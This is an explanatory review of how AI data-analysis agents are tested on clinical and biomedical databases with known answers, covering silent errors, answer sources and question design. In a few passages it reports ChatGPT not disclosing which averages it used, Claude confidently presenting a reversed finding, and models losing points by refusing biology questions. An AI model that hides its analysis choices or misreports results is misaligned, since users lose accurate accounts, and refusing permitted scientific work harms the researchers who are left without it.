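# Testing AI agents on clinical and biomedical data analysis with questions whose answers are known

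## What a data-analysis agent does and what a test with known answers measures

Hospitals and research laboratories keep much of their information in databases, including diagnoses, prescriptions, blood results, gene sequences and trial outcomes. Getting answers from these databases has usually required someone who can program. A doctor or biologist can now put a question in plain English to a data-analysis agent, which is software built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agent looks through the database, writes and runs the code, and replies with a number, a table or a plot. To measure how often an agent is right, researchers give it questions whose correct answers they already know and count how many of its answers match.

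### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database. An agent adds ordinary software, called the harness, that gives the model tools, which are functions such as "list the tables" or "run this piece of code". Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes how this works. The model writes a request for a tool, the harness carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before deciding what to do next. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent that had only four tools, for listing the databases, querying them, running Python code and submitting the answer. The three agents in that study called their language models between 16 and 31 times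 per question on average, so a single answer can depend on many small decisions.

In *Agentic genomics*, Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026) distinguish an agent, which runs code and acts on the output itself, from a chatbot that writes a script for the user to run. They sketch an agent that searches the protein-coding DNA of a child and both parents for variants that might cause disease. When a program rejects an index file partway through, the agent works out the cause, rebuilds the index and continues without human help. This is useful, but no experienced person has looked at the intermediate results, and Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent may pass over a borderline quality measure that a human analyst would have stopped to investigate.

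### One request, from question to plot

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an agent, "What share of our emergency patients got Lopressor, and how has that changed over the years?" The request is invented, but its difficulties come from *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025), which introduces EHR-ChatQA, a test built on two public databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-IV and eICU.

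The agent first has to decide what the question means. "Emergency patients" could be those with an urgent type of admission or those who came in through the emergency room, and Lee and colleagues point out that the database has a separate column for each. Each interpretation is a *reading* of the question, meaning a defensible way to turn it into an exact analysis. A question is *vague*, or underspecified, when it has two or more readings with different answers. The details that fix one reading, such as who counts, over what period, and as a share of what, make up its *specification*. The agent can ask the pharmacist a *clarifying question* or pick a reading itself. If it picks one without saying so, the pharmacist may never learn that the question had other readings.

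Next the agent inspects the database. A relational database consists of tables, in which each row describes one thing, such as an admission, and each column records one property of it. Layouts vary considerably between databases. eICU records a prescription as a single string, "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", while MIMIC-IV splits the drug, dose and unit across three columns. The user's word may also differ from the database's term, which is called a *value mismatch*. For example, a user may ask about Lopressor, a brand name, when the database lists the drug only as "metoprolol tartrate". An agent that searches for "Lopressor" then finds no patients. It should look for other names, but it could mistake zero for the answer, because a count can be zero.

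Once it has found the right tables and terms, the agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of relational databases. A query for the number of emergency patients on the drug might look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a.patient_id)
FROM admissions AS a
JOIN prescriptions AS p ON p.admission_id = a.admission_id
WHERE a.admit_source = 'emergency room'
  AND p.drug = 'metoprolol tartrate';
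```

The query starts from the table of admissions. The JOIN line matches each admission to the prescriptions with the same admission number, the WHERE lines keep only the rows that meet both conditions, and the SELECT line counts the remaining patients. DISTINCT makes the query count each patient once. Without it, a patient with five matching prescriptions would be counted five times, and the database would return the inflated number without an error.

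Joins can lose data as well as multiply it. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) show an agent that joined two tables without raising an error but dropped a whole year of records. In a clinical example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), the agent selects patients by visit date although the request concerns diagnosis date, so the query runs but returns the wrong group of patients.

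For statistics and plots, the agent usually writes code in Python or in R, a language made for statistical work. Its mistakes here are ordinary programming mistakes. In a cancer dataset that Ma and colleagues used, one agent's code looked for the text "MALE", which also occurs inside "FEMALE", and so mislabelled patients' sex. The agent also has to choose how to aggregate the data for a plot, since a line of yearly values may show sums, means or medians. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in charts work with ChatGPT over 60 sessions. ChatGPT switched between sums, averages and medians across sessions, and sometimes did not disclose which it had used.

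A correct computation can still be reported in a misleading sentence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online shopping. Google's Gemini chatbot reported that 31.30% of users left between filling a cart and starting to pay. In the data, 67.3% of the visitors in question had put something in a cart and 36% had reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all those visitors. Among those who had filled a cart, the share who left was 31.3/67.3, or about 47%. A reader who takes 31.3% as the share of people with a filled cart who left will underestimate how many give up. The pharmacist's percentage is ambiguous in the same way, because it could be a share of emergency patients or of patients on the drug.

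### Why testers want a reference answer

Most of the mistakes above are *silent errors*, which produce a plausible result and no error message. They seem to be common. Yan and colleagues reviewed 580 runs in which an agent called DS-STAR scored zero on one of three collections of data-analysis tasks. In 405 of them, or 70%, the agent delivered a normal-looking result with no sign of failure, even though DS-STAR includes a step for checking its own work.

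Such errors appeared when Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, asked Claude to redo a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. Claude got the original data but neither the paper nor its code. When Claude had to write its own analysis plan, all six runs in two of its three operating modes ended with 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of 5,978, because the code used a strict inequality where the original allowed equality. In another run, the code divided the follow-up period into too many intervals. This made the analysis look better than the correct one by raising the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how well a statistical model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The same run reversed one of the findings,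 so that eyes with better vision at the start seemed to keep good vision for a shorter time, and Claude confidently reported this as a paradox.

Studies of people outside medicine suggest that even a careful reader would struggle to catch such things from the reply alone. Law and colleagues showed 30 people only an agent's statements. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), these participants rated the false statements 1.63 and the true ones 1.11. The gap means little because the true and false statements covered different facts, but the participants clearly could not tell them apart. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) told ten marketing and sales professionals that the AI often makes mistakes and offered a bonus to the best performers. The professionals still missed many serious flaws, and all of them missed some.

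Omissions are probably the worst case. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, note that a reader can check a wrong label against its source but has nothing to check when a trial is missing from a list. Missing data can even look like a normal result. Corpas and colleagues describe a tool that agents can use to predict patients' responses to drugs from their genes. An early version returned "all-normal" results with recommended doses for 51 drugs when given an empty file. Its developers have since fixed this.

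A *reference answer*, also called ground truth, is the answer that the testers fix as correct before the agent starts. A *question set* is a collection of questions, each with its data and its reference answer. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest scoring rule, which gives the agent 1 when its answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The agent's accuracy is its average score over all questions. Reference answers can come from a published analysis, from a query that the testers have checked, or from an effect that they planted in the data.

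Requiring known answers limits what a test can cover. Ma and colleagues left out open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single stable answer, though much real analysis starts from such questions. A score also reflects the model, harness and tools together, not the language model alone. Ahn cites an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built medical calculators reduced GPT-based agents' error rate on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8%.

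### Exam questions, data questions and decisions about care

Exam scores, which often feature in news about AI in medicine, measure medical knowledge rather than data analysis. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in a paragraph. Language models have become very good at answering such questions. According to *From Small to Large* (2026), the best score on a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7%.

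A data-analysis question tests what the agent does with records. One question in Qiao and colleagues' set concerns patients whose first qualifying admission included a diagnosis of primary hyperparathyroidism and a cholesterol test. It asks for the average number of days until a later hospital stay with a test for the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. The reference answer is 439.40 days, which even an expert on the parathyroid glands could not supply without the database. Some medical knowledge helps, since the agent has to find the right diagnosis and test codes, but it doesn't need to know how to treat the disease.

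Deciding what to do for a particular patient is a different task, because the information arrives piece by piece, some of it never arrives, and a person bears the consequences. Exam performance carries over poorly even to simulations of this task. *AgentClinic* turns exam problems into encounters in which the model must question a simulated patient and order tests, and diagnostic accuracy can fall to less than a tenth of its original level. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found a similar gap with ten models, which scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines but only 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios drawn from real laboratory cases. Help from a capable model does not guarantee better results for its users either. In an experiment that *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites, people assisted by language models did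 no better than a control group without AI. Data-analysis tests, if anything, resemble patient care less than these tests do. Qiao and colleagues ask readers to treat their scores as evidence of database reasoning, not as direct evidence of clinical readiness.

### From single queries to live databases

The first question sets for data were much simpler than the pharmacist's request. Some put a small table directly into the model's input. Others, known as text-to-SQL sets, gave the model one clear question about one tidy database and expected one query back. Medical versions included MIMICSQL (2020), which used synthetic questions, and EHRSQL (2022), which drew on questions from more than 200 healthcare professionals, according to *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025). These sets typically covered fewer than a thousand patients, and the model never saw what its query returned. Scores eventually became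 hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues cite 91.2% for the best systems on Spider, a well-known general set, alongside audits that found errors in more than half of the entries examined in two other popular sets. High scores on curated questions may also overstate a system's ability. In *M3*, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 94% of a sample of 100 answerable questions from a 2024 successor to EHRSQL. In *Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application for database analyses in liver diseases*, clinicians asked 30 questions of their own about a liver-cancer database, and the chatbot got between 53% and 63% right. The two studies used different systems and data, so the wording of the questions is only one possible reason for the gap.

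In 2025 and 2026 researchers moved to databases that the agent can explore. EHR-ChatQA, from 2025, has 366 tasks in which a second language model plays a user who starts with a vague question. Its builders renamed every table and column because leading models had often memorised the originals. Qiao and colleagues' EHR-Complex followed in June 2026 with about 52,000 tasks on the full MIMIC-IV database, which holds the records of 365,000 patients in 31 tables. The best of the twelve models compared scored 62.3%. Questions about groups of patients were much harder than questions about single patients. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 85% on single patients and 40% on groups, where a small filtering error can change who is included without being noticed. The twelve did not include the strongest models of the time. When Qiao and colleagues ran four stronger configurations to check the questions, at least one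 of the four solved about three-quarters of the test. Outside medicine, Ma and colleagues wrote 104 questions that each draw on several databases, with inconsistent identifiers and facts embedded in free text. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on a single attempt.

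## Where the correct answers come from

Reference answers are hard to get, and testers get them in five main ways. They take the answer from a published paper, run an expert's query, plant a pattern in a real table, simulate the data from scratch, or ask about a fact that the laboratory recorded when it produced the data.

### Results from published papers

Medical journals contain many questions that researchers have already answered from data. In *BIODSA-1K*, Wang, Danek and Sun (2025) collected such questions using cBioPortal, a public collection of cancer datasets linked to the papers written from them. They downloaded the datasets and the papers' abstracts, then used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract each claim along with the analysis and result that supported it. This gave 1,029 hypotheses from 329 publications. A typical task involves six tables, with an average of 879 columns each.

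The agent gets a hypothesis and the dataset, and answers "true", "false" or "non-verifiable". Wang and colleagues made the non-verifiable hypotheses by pairing a dataset with a claim from a paper about unrelated data. For example, if the dataset has no mutation counts, an agent cannot check whether prostate cancers that have spread to the brain carry more mutations than those that have spread elsewhere. Agents built on GPT-4o and o3-mini, both now old, accepted between 5% and 16% of the false hypotheses and rejected between 9% and 19% of the true ones, depending on the agent and the type of study. Because an agent can guess correctly when there are only three possible answers, Wang and colleagues also used a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, to check how much of the paper's evidence the agent had reproduced.

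*Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder task called RWE-bench. The agent must redo an entire observational study, which analyses existing records instead of assigning treatments, in the MIMIC-IV database. The researchers started with 1,374 articles and kept the 162 that were usable. Each article's methods section becomes the agent's instructions, and its abstract supplies the reference answers. A language model picks out the sentences that report results, and every number in them becomes a blank for the agent to fill. The researchers then read the methods and deleted anything that revealed a result. They also had a language model try to fill the blanks from the instructions alone, and corrected the text where necessary.

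Papers typically leave out some of the analysis choices behind their published answers. Li and colleagues had to add some missing details by hand, such as formulas. Other omissions are too small to notice. For example, a methods section can easily fail to say whether an inequality is strict, a choice that changed the number of eyes in the macular degeneration analysis. If the agent's number differs from the paper's, the tester cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or made a different choice on a point the paper left open.

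This is a reason to score such studies loosely, as Li and colleagues do. When the result is a ratio that compares the risk in two groups, where 1 means no difference, the agent's ratio must fall on the same side of 1 as the paper's, and both confidence intervals must include 1 or both must exclude it. If a paper reports 1.40 (1.10 to 1.78), an agent that finds 1.15 (1.02 to 1.30) gets credit, but one that finds 1.38 (0.98 to 1.94) does not, because its interval includes 1, even though 1.38 is much closer to the published figure.

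Even with this rule, the best agent matched all of a study's scored results in only 39.9% of tasks. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so current agents would probably do better. The harness also made a large difference. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 30.9% of tasks in one harness and 1.2% in another, where it often stopped after its first answer with a question about whether to continue.

Published conclusions can also be wrong, or hold only for the patients in the study. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works for only some patients. In 2011 a paper reported that a genetic variant predicted who would respond, a finding that held in two groups of patients. A year later, researchers who tested the variant in people with pre-diabetes found no such effect. An analysis that pooled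 five groups then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A tester could have taken three different reference answers from these papers. A score against published results measures agreement with the papers, so an agent that corrected an error in one of them would lose a point.

### Queries written by experts

Testers can avoid the problem of missing methods by writing the method themselves as a database query and using the result as the reference answer. In October 2026, Roy Choudhury and colleagues used a set of questions made this way. The questions cover a table of 159 trial records for immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours.

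Clinicians developed the first questions and approved them, and each question had a matching query. A program then changed one thing in each query, either a condition or the columns it returned. Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues (2026), in *FD-NL2SQL*, an earlier paper from the same group, mention swapping an operator or a column. Suppose an expert approved this query, which is invented and uses simplified names:

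```sql
SELECT trial_name
FROM trials
WHERE cancer_type = 'bladder cancer'
  AND enrolment > 500;
```

Changing `>` to `<` produces a new query, and running it produces the new reference answer. A language model then phrases the query as a question, "Which bladder cancer trials enrolled fewer than 500 patients?" Because only one thing changes, the new query stays close to one that an expert approved. The builders kept it only if it ran without an error and returned at least one record, which removes pointless combinations of conditions. This gave them 1,500 questions without asking clinicians to write a query for each.

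The weakness of this method is that the language model may write a question that doesn't match the query, in which case the reference answer is for a different question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that any such mismatches lower the score that every system can reach. Each of the eight systems they compared exactly reproduced the reference result on fewer than 60% of the questions, and it is unclear how many of the failures were the systems' fault. The audits of popular text-to-SQL sets mentioned earlier suggest that the problem can be serious.

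*SCOPE* (2026) provides a second set of 1,500 questions, about attributes that the table implies but does not store. For instance, the table may list the drug nivolumab without stating that it blocks the protein PD-1, and a clinician may want the trials sorted by the protein they target. A query can find the trials but cannot return the missing attribute, so the reference values come from separately written functions that the systems under test never saw. The testers also hid any column that would have revealed the answer.

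For 71 of these questions on derived attributes, no trial in the table met the conditions, so the correct answer was an empty table. A system has to select the trials first and then work out the attribute for each one. If a clinician asks for the drug target in every phase 3 trial on some rare cancer and the table contains no such trial, the clinician needs to learn that there are none. Any row in the reply would have to come from a trial that fails one of the conditions or does not exist.

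The drawback is that a system can earn a point by accident when the correct answer is an empty table, because a value mismatch, such as an unrecognised brand name, can also produce one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because some tasks, such as refusing a refund, leave the database unchanged. The risk is much smaller for the trial questions, where a system that always returned an empty table would be right on 71 of 1,500, or 4.7%.

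Some of the derived-attribute questions are also vague. One family does not specify which of the table's endpoint columns to use (an endpoint is an outcome used to judge a treatment in a trial). Roy Choudhury and colleagues' system got none of these right. An expert's approval of a template evidently does not guarantee that every question made from it has one defensible answer.

### Patterns planted in real tables

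A tester can also create a known answer by changing the data. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) plants effects and defects in public tables on housing, transport, energy use and machine maintenance. One of its 17 question templates plants a relationship shaped like an upside-down U, in which the outcome is highest at some middle value. For example, a program might pick temperature as the column to use in a table of bike rentals, and rentals would then be highest at some middle temperature.

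The program first adds a bump to the outcome. If *y* is the number of rentals at temperature *x*, the new number is *y* + *g*(*x*), where *g* peaks at some temperature *c* and decreases on both sides. The program records what it changed.

A second program then examines the edited table, because patterns already in the data may hide the bump. It sorts the rows by temperature and divides them into five groups of equal size (200 rows each in a table of 1,000). One group must have a higher average outcome than all the others, *c* must lie within that group, and the outcome must clearly rise and then fall. If the bump fails these checks, the table does not enter the question set. For some templates, the program first tries another column or another random draw.

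A third program computes the reference answer, which is the column's name and the peak's location. It takes the name from the saved record but has to work out the location from the edited table, because the peak there may not be at *c*. Suppose rentals already rose by *b* per degree, and the bump has the form −*a*(*x* − *c*)². The total, *bx* − *a*(*x* − *c*)², is highest where its slope, *b* − 2*a*(*x* − *c*), equals zero, at *x* = *c* + *b*/(2*a*). With *c* = 20 degrees, *b* = 10 and *a* = 2, the visible peak is at 22.5 degrees. If the reference answer were 20, an agent that located the peak correctly would be marked wrong. The program therefore fits two smooth curves to the edited data, finds the highest point of each and averages the two. Jia and colleagues accept any reply within 5% of this value, a margin called the *tolerance*.

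The agent sees only the edited table and is asked which column has an inverted-U relationship with the outcome and where the peak lies. Six tables gave 70 valid combinations of table and template, each with two wordings of the question. Six recent models averaged 65% on these questions, so they were hard enough to be useful.

The typical weakness of planting a pattern is that other columns may show a similar one. The three checks for the inverted U cover only the altered column, so if another column already had a natural peak, an agent could reasonably name that column and still be marked wrong. For some other templates, Jia and colleagues require the planted pattern to be stronger than those in competing columns by a margin. Questions about "importance" have a similar problem, because different statistical methods can rank the same columns differently, and the reference answer follows only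 one of them.

Planted patterns also reflect what the builders expect analysts to look for, and some imitate real findings. In one set of hospital data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, which researchers attributed to earlier intensive care and more aggressive treatment. Jia and colleagues plant a comparable anomaly by giving one category an unusually high or low average outcome. But none of their six tables contains medical data, so the scores don't show whether an agent can handle diagnosis codes or prescriptions.

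### Simulated trials

In a simulation, the tester generates the whole dataset and chooses the true effect. This is especially attractive for clinical trials because, as Clifton (2026) points out in *TrialAgentBench*, real trials are expensive, involve people, and never show what would have happened under a different decision. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has nearly 3,500 tasks that use the records of a fictional drug company. In some tasks the agent analyzes a single trial, and in others it manages a drug's development over several phases with a limited budget and limited time.

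Clifton scores an analysis by rerunning the agent's code on new simulated trials. A single trial is a poor test because even a sound method misses the true effect by chance, and a flawed one can hit it. Suppose a simulated drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points. In one trial, the sound method might estimate 6.1 and the flawed one 5.0. Over a thousand trials, the sound method's estimates would average about 5, and the flawed method's would not. Repetition also lets Clifton test the confidence intervals. If an analysis reports 95% intervals, about 95 in every 100 should contain the true effect.

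This requires the agent to save code that works on other data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) instructs the agent to save a standalone program that applies its chosen analysis to any dataset with the same columns. The agent then needs to run only once, while the program can run thousands of times with little computation. Rerunning the program repeats the analysis but not the agent's choice of analysis. If the agent chose its method after looking at the first dataset, the reruns don't show what it would have chosen after looking at another.

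Clifton tested 24 models. Working from raw, messy trial records, the strongest came within 6% of an analysis that takes account of how the data arose, even when the data violated an assumption. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 95% of the time. The best model's gap to that analysis was 3.5%, down from 19% the year before, and the share of tasks with a serious miss fell from 15% to 1%.

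The agents were much worse at making decisions. The strongest agents were too cautious about recording errors. An error of the same size in both groups of a trial cancels out when an analyst subtracts one average from the other, but these agents still corrected for the errors in 83% of the tasks in which they were equal. In the development programmes, Clifton compared the agents with an oracle, an imaginary decision-maker who knows the truth. The best agent achieved 48% of the oracle's value, while a developer that followed fixed rules achieved 58%. The other agents did worse, with shortfalls of 24% to 66%. Clifton identifies weaknesses in judging when to correct the data, what further evidence to buy and when to stop. A high score for analysing trials is therefore poor evidence that an agent can run a drug programme.

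The main concern about simulation is that the invented data may not resemble real data. A simulated trial contains only the data problems its author thought of, and an agent may handle those well but fail on others. Simulated patient cases can also be too easy. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the case descriptions typical of such tests with reconstructions of what the staff knew when the patient arrived. Models' diagnostic accuracy was 11 to 20 percentage points higher with the typical descriptions. Deleting disease names did not eliminate the difference, so other parts of the text must also contain clues. The study recommends that builders also report how much of the diagnostic information in real test results is preserved in simulated ones.

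Testers can make a simulation more realistic by basing its patients on data from real people. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) does this for bioequivalence studies, which check whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. The researchers draw participants at random from real studies, remove the average difference between the two versions and add a difference they choose. The method, which closely resembles planting a pattern, preserves the natural variation between people and within one person from dose to dose, and the researchers know the true difference exactly.

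### Facts about how the data arose

Laboratories often know something about a sample that the measurements only imply, such as which gene they switched off or which organ the tissue came from. For BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, experts collected real biological datasets, withheld a fact of this kind and asked for it. In one question, the agent receives RNA sequences from a patient and must identify the virus the patient had, which a separate laboratory test had already established. In another, it must identify which two samples came from the parents of a third sample's donor. The reference answer does not depend on any scientist's interpretation, and the agent may use any method. Each question's author had to submit a worked analysis showing that the data contained evidence for the answer.

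To find out how hard the questions were for people, Anthropic gave each one to up to five experts. For 76 of the questions, at least one expert got the right answer. Anthropic checked the rest and removed four as faulty, which left 23 "human-difficult" questions and 99 in all. Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model, was right 30% of the time on those 23. Because a question counts as human-solvable if a single expert gets it right, 76 out of 99 is what a panel can solve together. A typical expert working alone would presumably solve fewer.

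Claude Opus 4.6 was also less consistent on the human-difficult questions. It tried every question five times. Of the questions it got right at least once, it answered 86% of the human-solvable ones and 44% of the human-difficult ones correctly on four or five attempts.

Scores have risen since then. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard dated November 5, 2026, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first of 30 models with 81.11%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.26%. Each score is an average of three runs. Vals AI counts 56 wrong attempts by GPT-6 Astra, which implies 270 attempts in total, or 90 questions per run instead of the original 99. First and third place are therefore about five attempts apart, too few to show that one model is better. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.95 per question, while GPT-6.1 Sol costs $0.37. Vals AI also counts refusals as failures, so a model can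 lose points because its safety filter blocks biology questions rather than because its analysis is poor.

The typical flaw of this source is that some questions may be impossible to answer. The worked analyses show that the data contain the signal, but confirming a known answer is much easier than finding it from scratch. When neither people nor models have solved a question, Anthropic cannot be sure that it is solvable. The data are real, but the questions differ somewhat from those in real research. A biologist normally knows which organ a sample came from and wants to learn something else from it.

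### Which source suits which purpose

The table compares the five sources. The judgements are rough, and a careful builder can do better than the table suggests.

| Source of the answer | Realism | Cost | Risk from memorised data | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Real data and real research questions | Automatic extraction, then checks by hand | High, since the papers are public | Needs new papers |
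| Expert queries | Real data, with questions as realistic as the experts make them | Expert time at the start, then cheap variants | Low for a private database, higher for a public one | More edits, or the same queries on updated data |
| Planted patterns | Real background, artificial effect | Programming at the start, then low | Low, since the original table lacks the answer | A new random seed |
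| Simulation | Depends on the simulator | Building the simulator, then low | Low | Newly generated data |
| Facts about how the data arose | Real data, slightly artificial questions | Expert time for every question | Moderate, since the withheld fact may be public | Needs new datasets |

Memorisation is a problem because language models learn from public text, which can include the tables that testers use. Jia and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bordt and colleagues, which found that models can memorise popular tables and do better on tables in their training data. A model trained on a well-known table of Californian house prices may answer from memory that income predicts price, without analysing the data. Its score then overstates how well it would do on a hospital's private records.

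A planted pattern largely removes this advantage. If the tester has altered the table so that another column matters most, the remembered answer is wrong and the agent has to examine the data. Jia and colleagues concede that familiar column names and general knowledge may still help. Renaming tables and columns, as Lee and colleagues did for EHR-ChatQA, makes a database harder to recognise but does not change the answers. Published results are the most vulnerable to recall, because the reference answer may be in an abstract that the model was trained on. The check in RWE-bench, where a language model tried to fill the blanks from the instructions, was designed to find answers that the instructions reveal, not studies that the agent remembers.

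It is hard to say what should count as memorisation in BioMysteryBench. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes recognised a sequence on sight where human experts had used an algorithm or a database, and that it solved some questions that humans found difficult by combining its knowledge of the literature with new analysis. Using knowledge this way is legitimate and useful. Recalling the published description of the particular dataset would not be legitimate, but the final answer would look the same. Vals AI limits the agents' internet access to software repositories and the biological databases they need. It also tells its model judge to flag cheating, and has observed none.

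Any published question set may end up in the training data of later models, so it also matters how easily new questions can be made. Planted patterns and simulations are the easiest to renew, because the same programs can generate new data with new answers. Expert queries come next, because rerunning them on a database that keeps growing, such as a table of trials, gives new reference answers, although someone should check that the questions still make sense. Published results and laboratory facts need new source material each time, and usually more work from people.

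To test whether an agent works on a hospital's records, the hospital should have its own experts write queries, because the other sources would not normally test its table layout and local vocabulary. Some of those queries should have "none" as the correct answer. Planted patterns suit a developer who wants to know whether an agent can discover an effect that the question does not name. Simulation is the best way to find out whether a statistical method is sound, because the tester knows the true effect and can repeat the test as often as they want. It is also the only one of the five sources that can readily be used to score a chain of decisions, since the tester can calculate what other decisions would have achieved.

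Published studies are the most natural test of whether an agent can carry a long analysis from raw records to a result, provided the scoring allows for choices the paper left open. Laboratory facts work well in exploratory biology, where very different methods can lead to the same answer. For a purchase or other consequential decision, combining at least two sources of answers would be sensible, because an agent can use sound statistics on simulated data and still be unable to find the right patients in a real database. A few dozen expert queries would probably reveal that problem.

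## Writing questions that have one defensible answer

A score is fair only if a competent analyst, given the question and the data, would reach only the reference answer. Everyday clinical questions often fail this standard because colleagues leave out what they expect each other to know.

### From three answers to one

Suppose a registry lists 50 lung-cancer patients whose tumours have a mutation in EGFR, a gene that helps control cell growth. Of these patients, 40 received a drug that targets the mutated protein, 36 of the 40 had a follow-up scan, and 24 responded, meaning their tumours shrank. A doctor asks, "What share of EGFR patients responded?"

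The answer could be 24/50 (48%), 24/40 (60%) or 24/36 (66.7%). A health planner may want the 48%, which is the share of patients with the mutation whom the drug is helping. A patient about to start the drug would care more about the 60%. The 66.7% describes the patients whose outcome is known. If a tester asks the question in this form and fixes 60% as the reference answer, the tester will mark two defensible replies wrong.

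The tester can remove the unwanted readings one at a time, first by specifying the denominator in the question "Of the EGFR patients who received the targeted drug, what share responded?" This excludes the ten untreated patients and rules out 48%. But four treated patients never had a scan, and an analyst might leave them out because nobody knows whether they responded, so the question also needs a rule for missing data. Adding "Count patients without a follow-up scan as non-responders" leaves 60% as the only answer. Cancer trials commonly use this rule because patients who miss a scan may have been too ill to attend, and leaving them out could make the drug look better than it is.

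These three readings differ only in the denominator, but the numerator can vary too. "Responded" might mean that the tumours shrank by at least 30% on one scan, or that a second scan confirmed the shrinkage. If second scans confirmed only 20 of the 24 responses, an analyst who requires confirmation would get 20/40, or 50%. To catch such cases, the tester can go through every element of the specification.

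| Element | What to settle | Choice for the EGFR question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose records are eligible | Registry patients with lung cancer and an EGFR mutation |
| Definitions | What each term means in the data | "Responded" means shrinkage of at least 30% on any follow-up scan |
| Time window | Which dates count | From the first dose to the end of the records |
| Denominator | What the share is a share of | Patients who received at least one dose of the drug |
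| Statistic | What to calculate, and per what unit | A percentage of patients, counting each patient once |
| Missing data | What to do about gaps | Patients without a scan count as non-responders |
| Form of the answer | Unit and rounding | A percentage with one decimal place |

The finished question might read: "Among registry patients with lung cancer and an EGFR mutation who received at least one dose of the targeted drug, what percentage had tumour shrinkage of at least 30% on any follow-up scan, at any time after the first dose? Count patients without a follow-up scan as non-responders, and give one decimal place." The answer is 60.0%.

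A practical rule is to calculate the answer under each reading of an element and spell the element out only when the answers differ by more than the tolerance. If all 24 responses came within six months, for example, a six-month limit would not change the answer, and the question could leave the window out. Too much detail weakens the test, because a question that names the columns and filters to use tests little more than whether the agent can turn instructions into code. With the wording above, the agent still has to find where the registry records mutations, recognise the drug under its various names, and count patients rather than scans.

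### Checking that no other answer is defensible

The person who writes a question can easily miss its other readings because they already know which one they meant. A second expert should therefore solve the question independently, with the data but without the reference answer. If the two experts disagree, the tester has to find out whether one of them made a mistake or the question allows both answers. Asking the second expert to review a worked solution is quicker but less reliable, because someone who has just read "24/40" may never think of 24/36. Independent agreement doesn't prove that a question has only one defensible answer, particularly if both experts work in the same department and share its habits.

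The tester can also run an *ablation*, which means removing or altering one step of the intended analysis at a time to see how the answer changes. If a change that another competent analyst might reasonably have made moves the answer outside the tolerance, the question is vague or the tolerance is too tight. An agent can pass without doing the analysis properly if a flawed shortcut, such as skipping a necessary step, still gives an answer within the tolerance.

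In the EGFR example, dropping the four patients without scans changes the answer from 60% to 66.7%. If the question has no rule for missing data, dropping them is a sound alternative, so the test fails the check. Once the rule is added, dropping them is an error, and the tolerance should be narrow enough to catch it.

### Sparse prompts in GeneBench

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) applied these checks to 103 problems in genetics and related fields. OpenAI released the problems, which use simulated data, in April 2026. Each problem has 3 to 13 decision points, where a plausible wrong choice materially changes the result. The prompts define the quantity to estimate and the form of the answer but deliberately give no hints about the method.

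One problem concerns LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease. The agent receives records of 520 people invited to a study, with data on 60 genetic variants. It must name the variant most strongly associated with LDL cholesterol and estimate both its effect per copy and the group's average LDL cholesterol. The prompt specifies "untreated fasting LDL-C in the invited cohort", and almost every word of that phrase rules out another interpretation of the question.

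"Untreated" matters because some participants take statins, which make their laboratory cholesterol values lower than their untreated levels would be. "Invited cohort" matters because only 235 of the 520 invitees came for the laboratory test, and people with high cholesterol were more likely to come. Of the fifth of invitees with the highest readings on an earlier capillary test, 76% attended, compared with 15% of the lowest fifth. As in the EGFR question, the tester has to state whether the answer should describe everyone or only those with a measurement.

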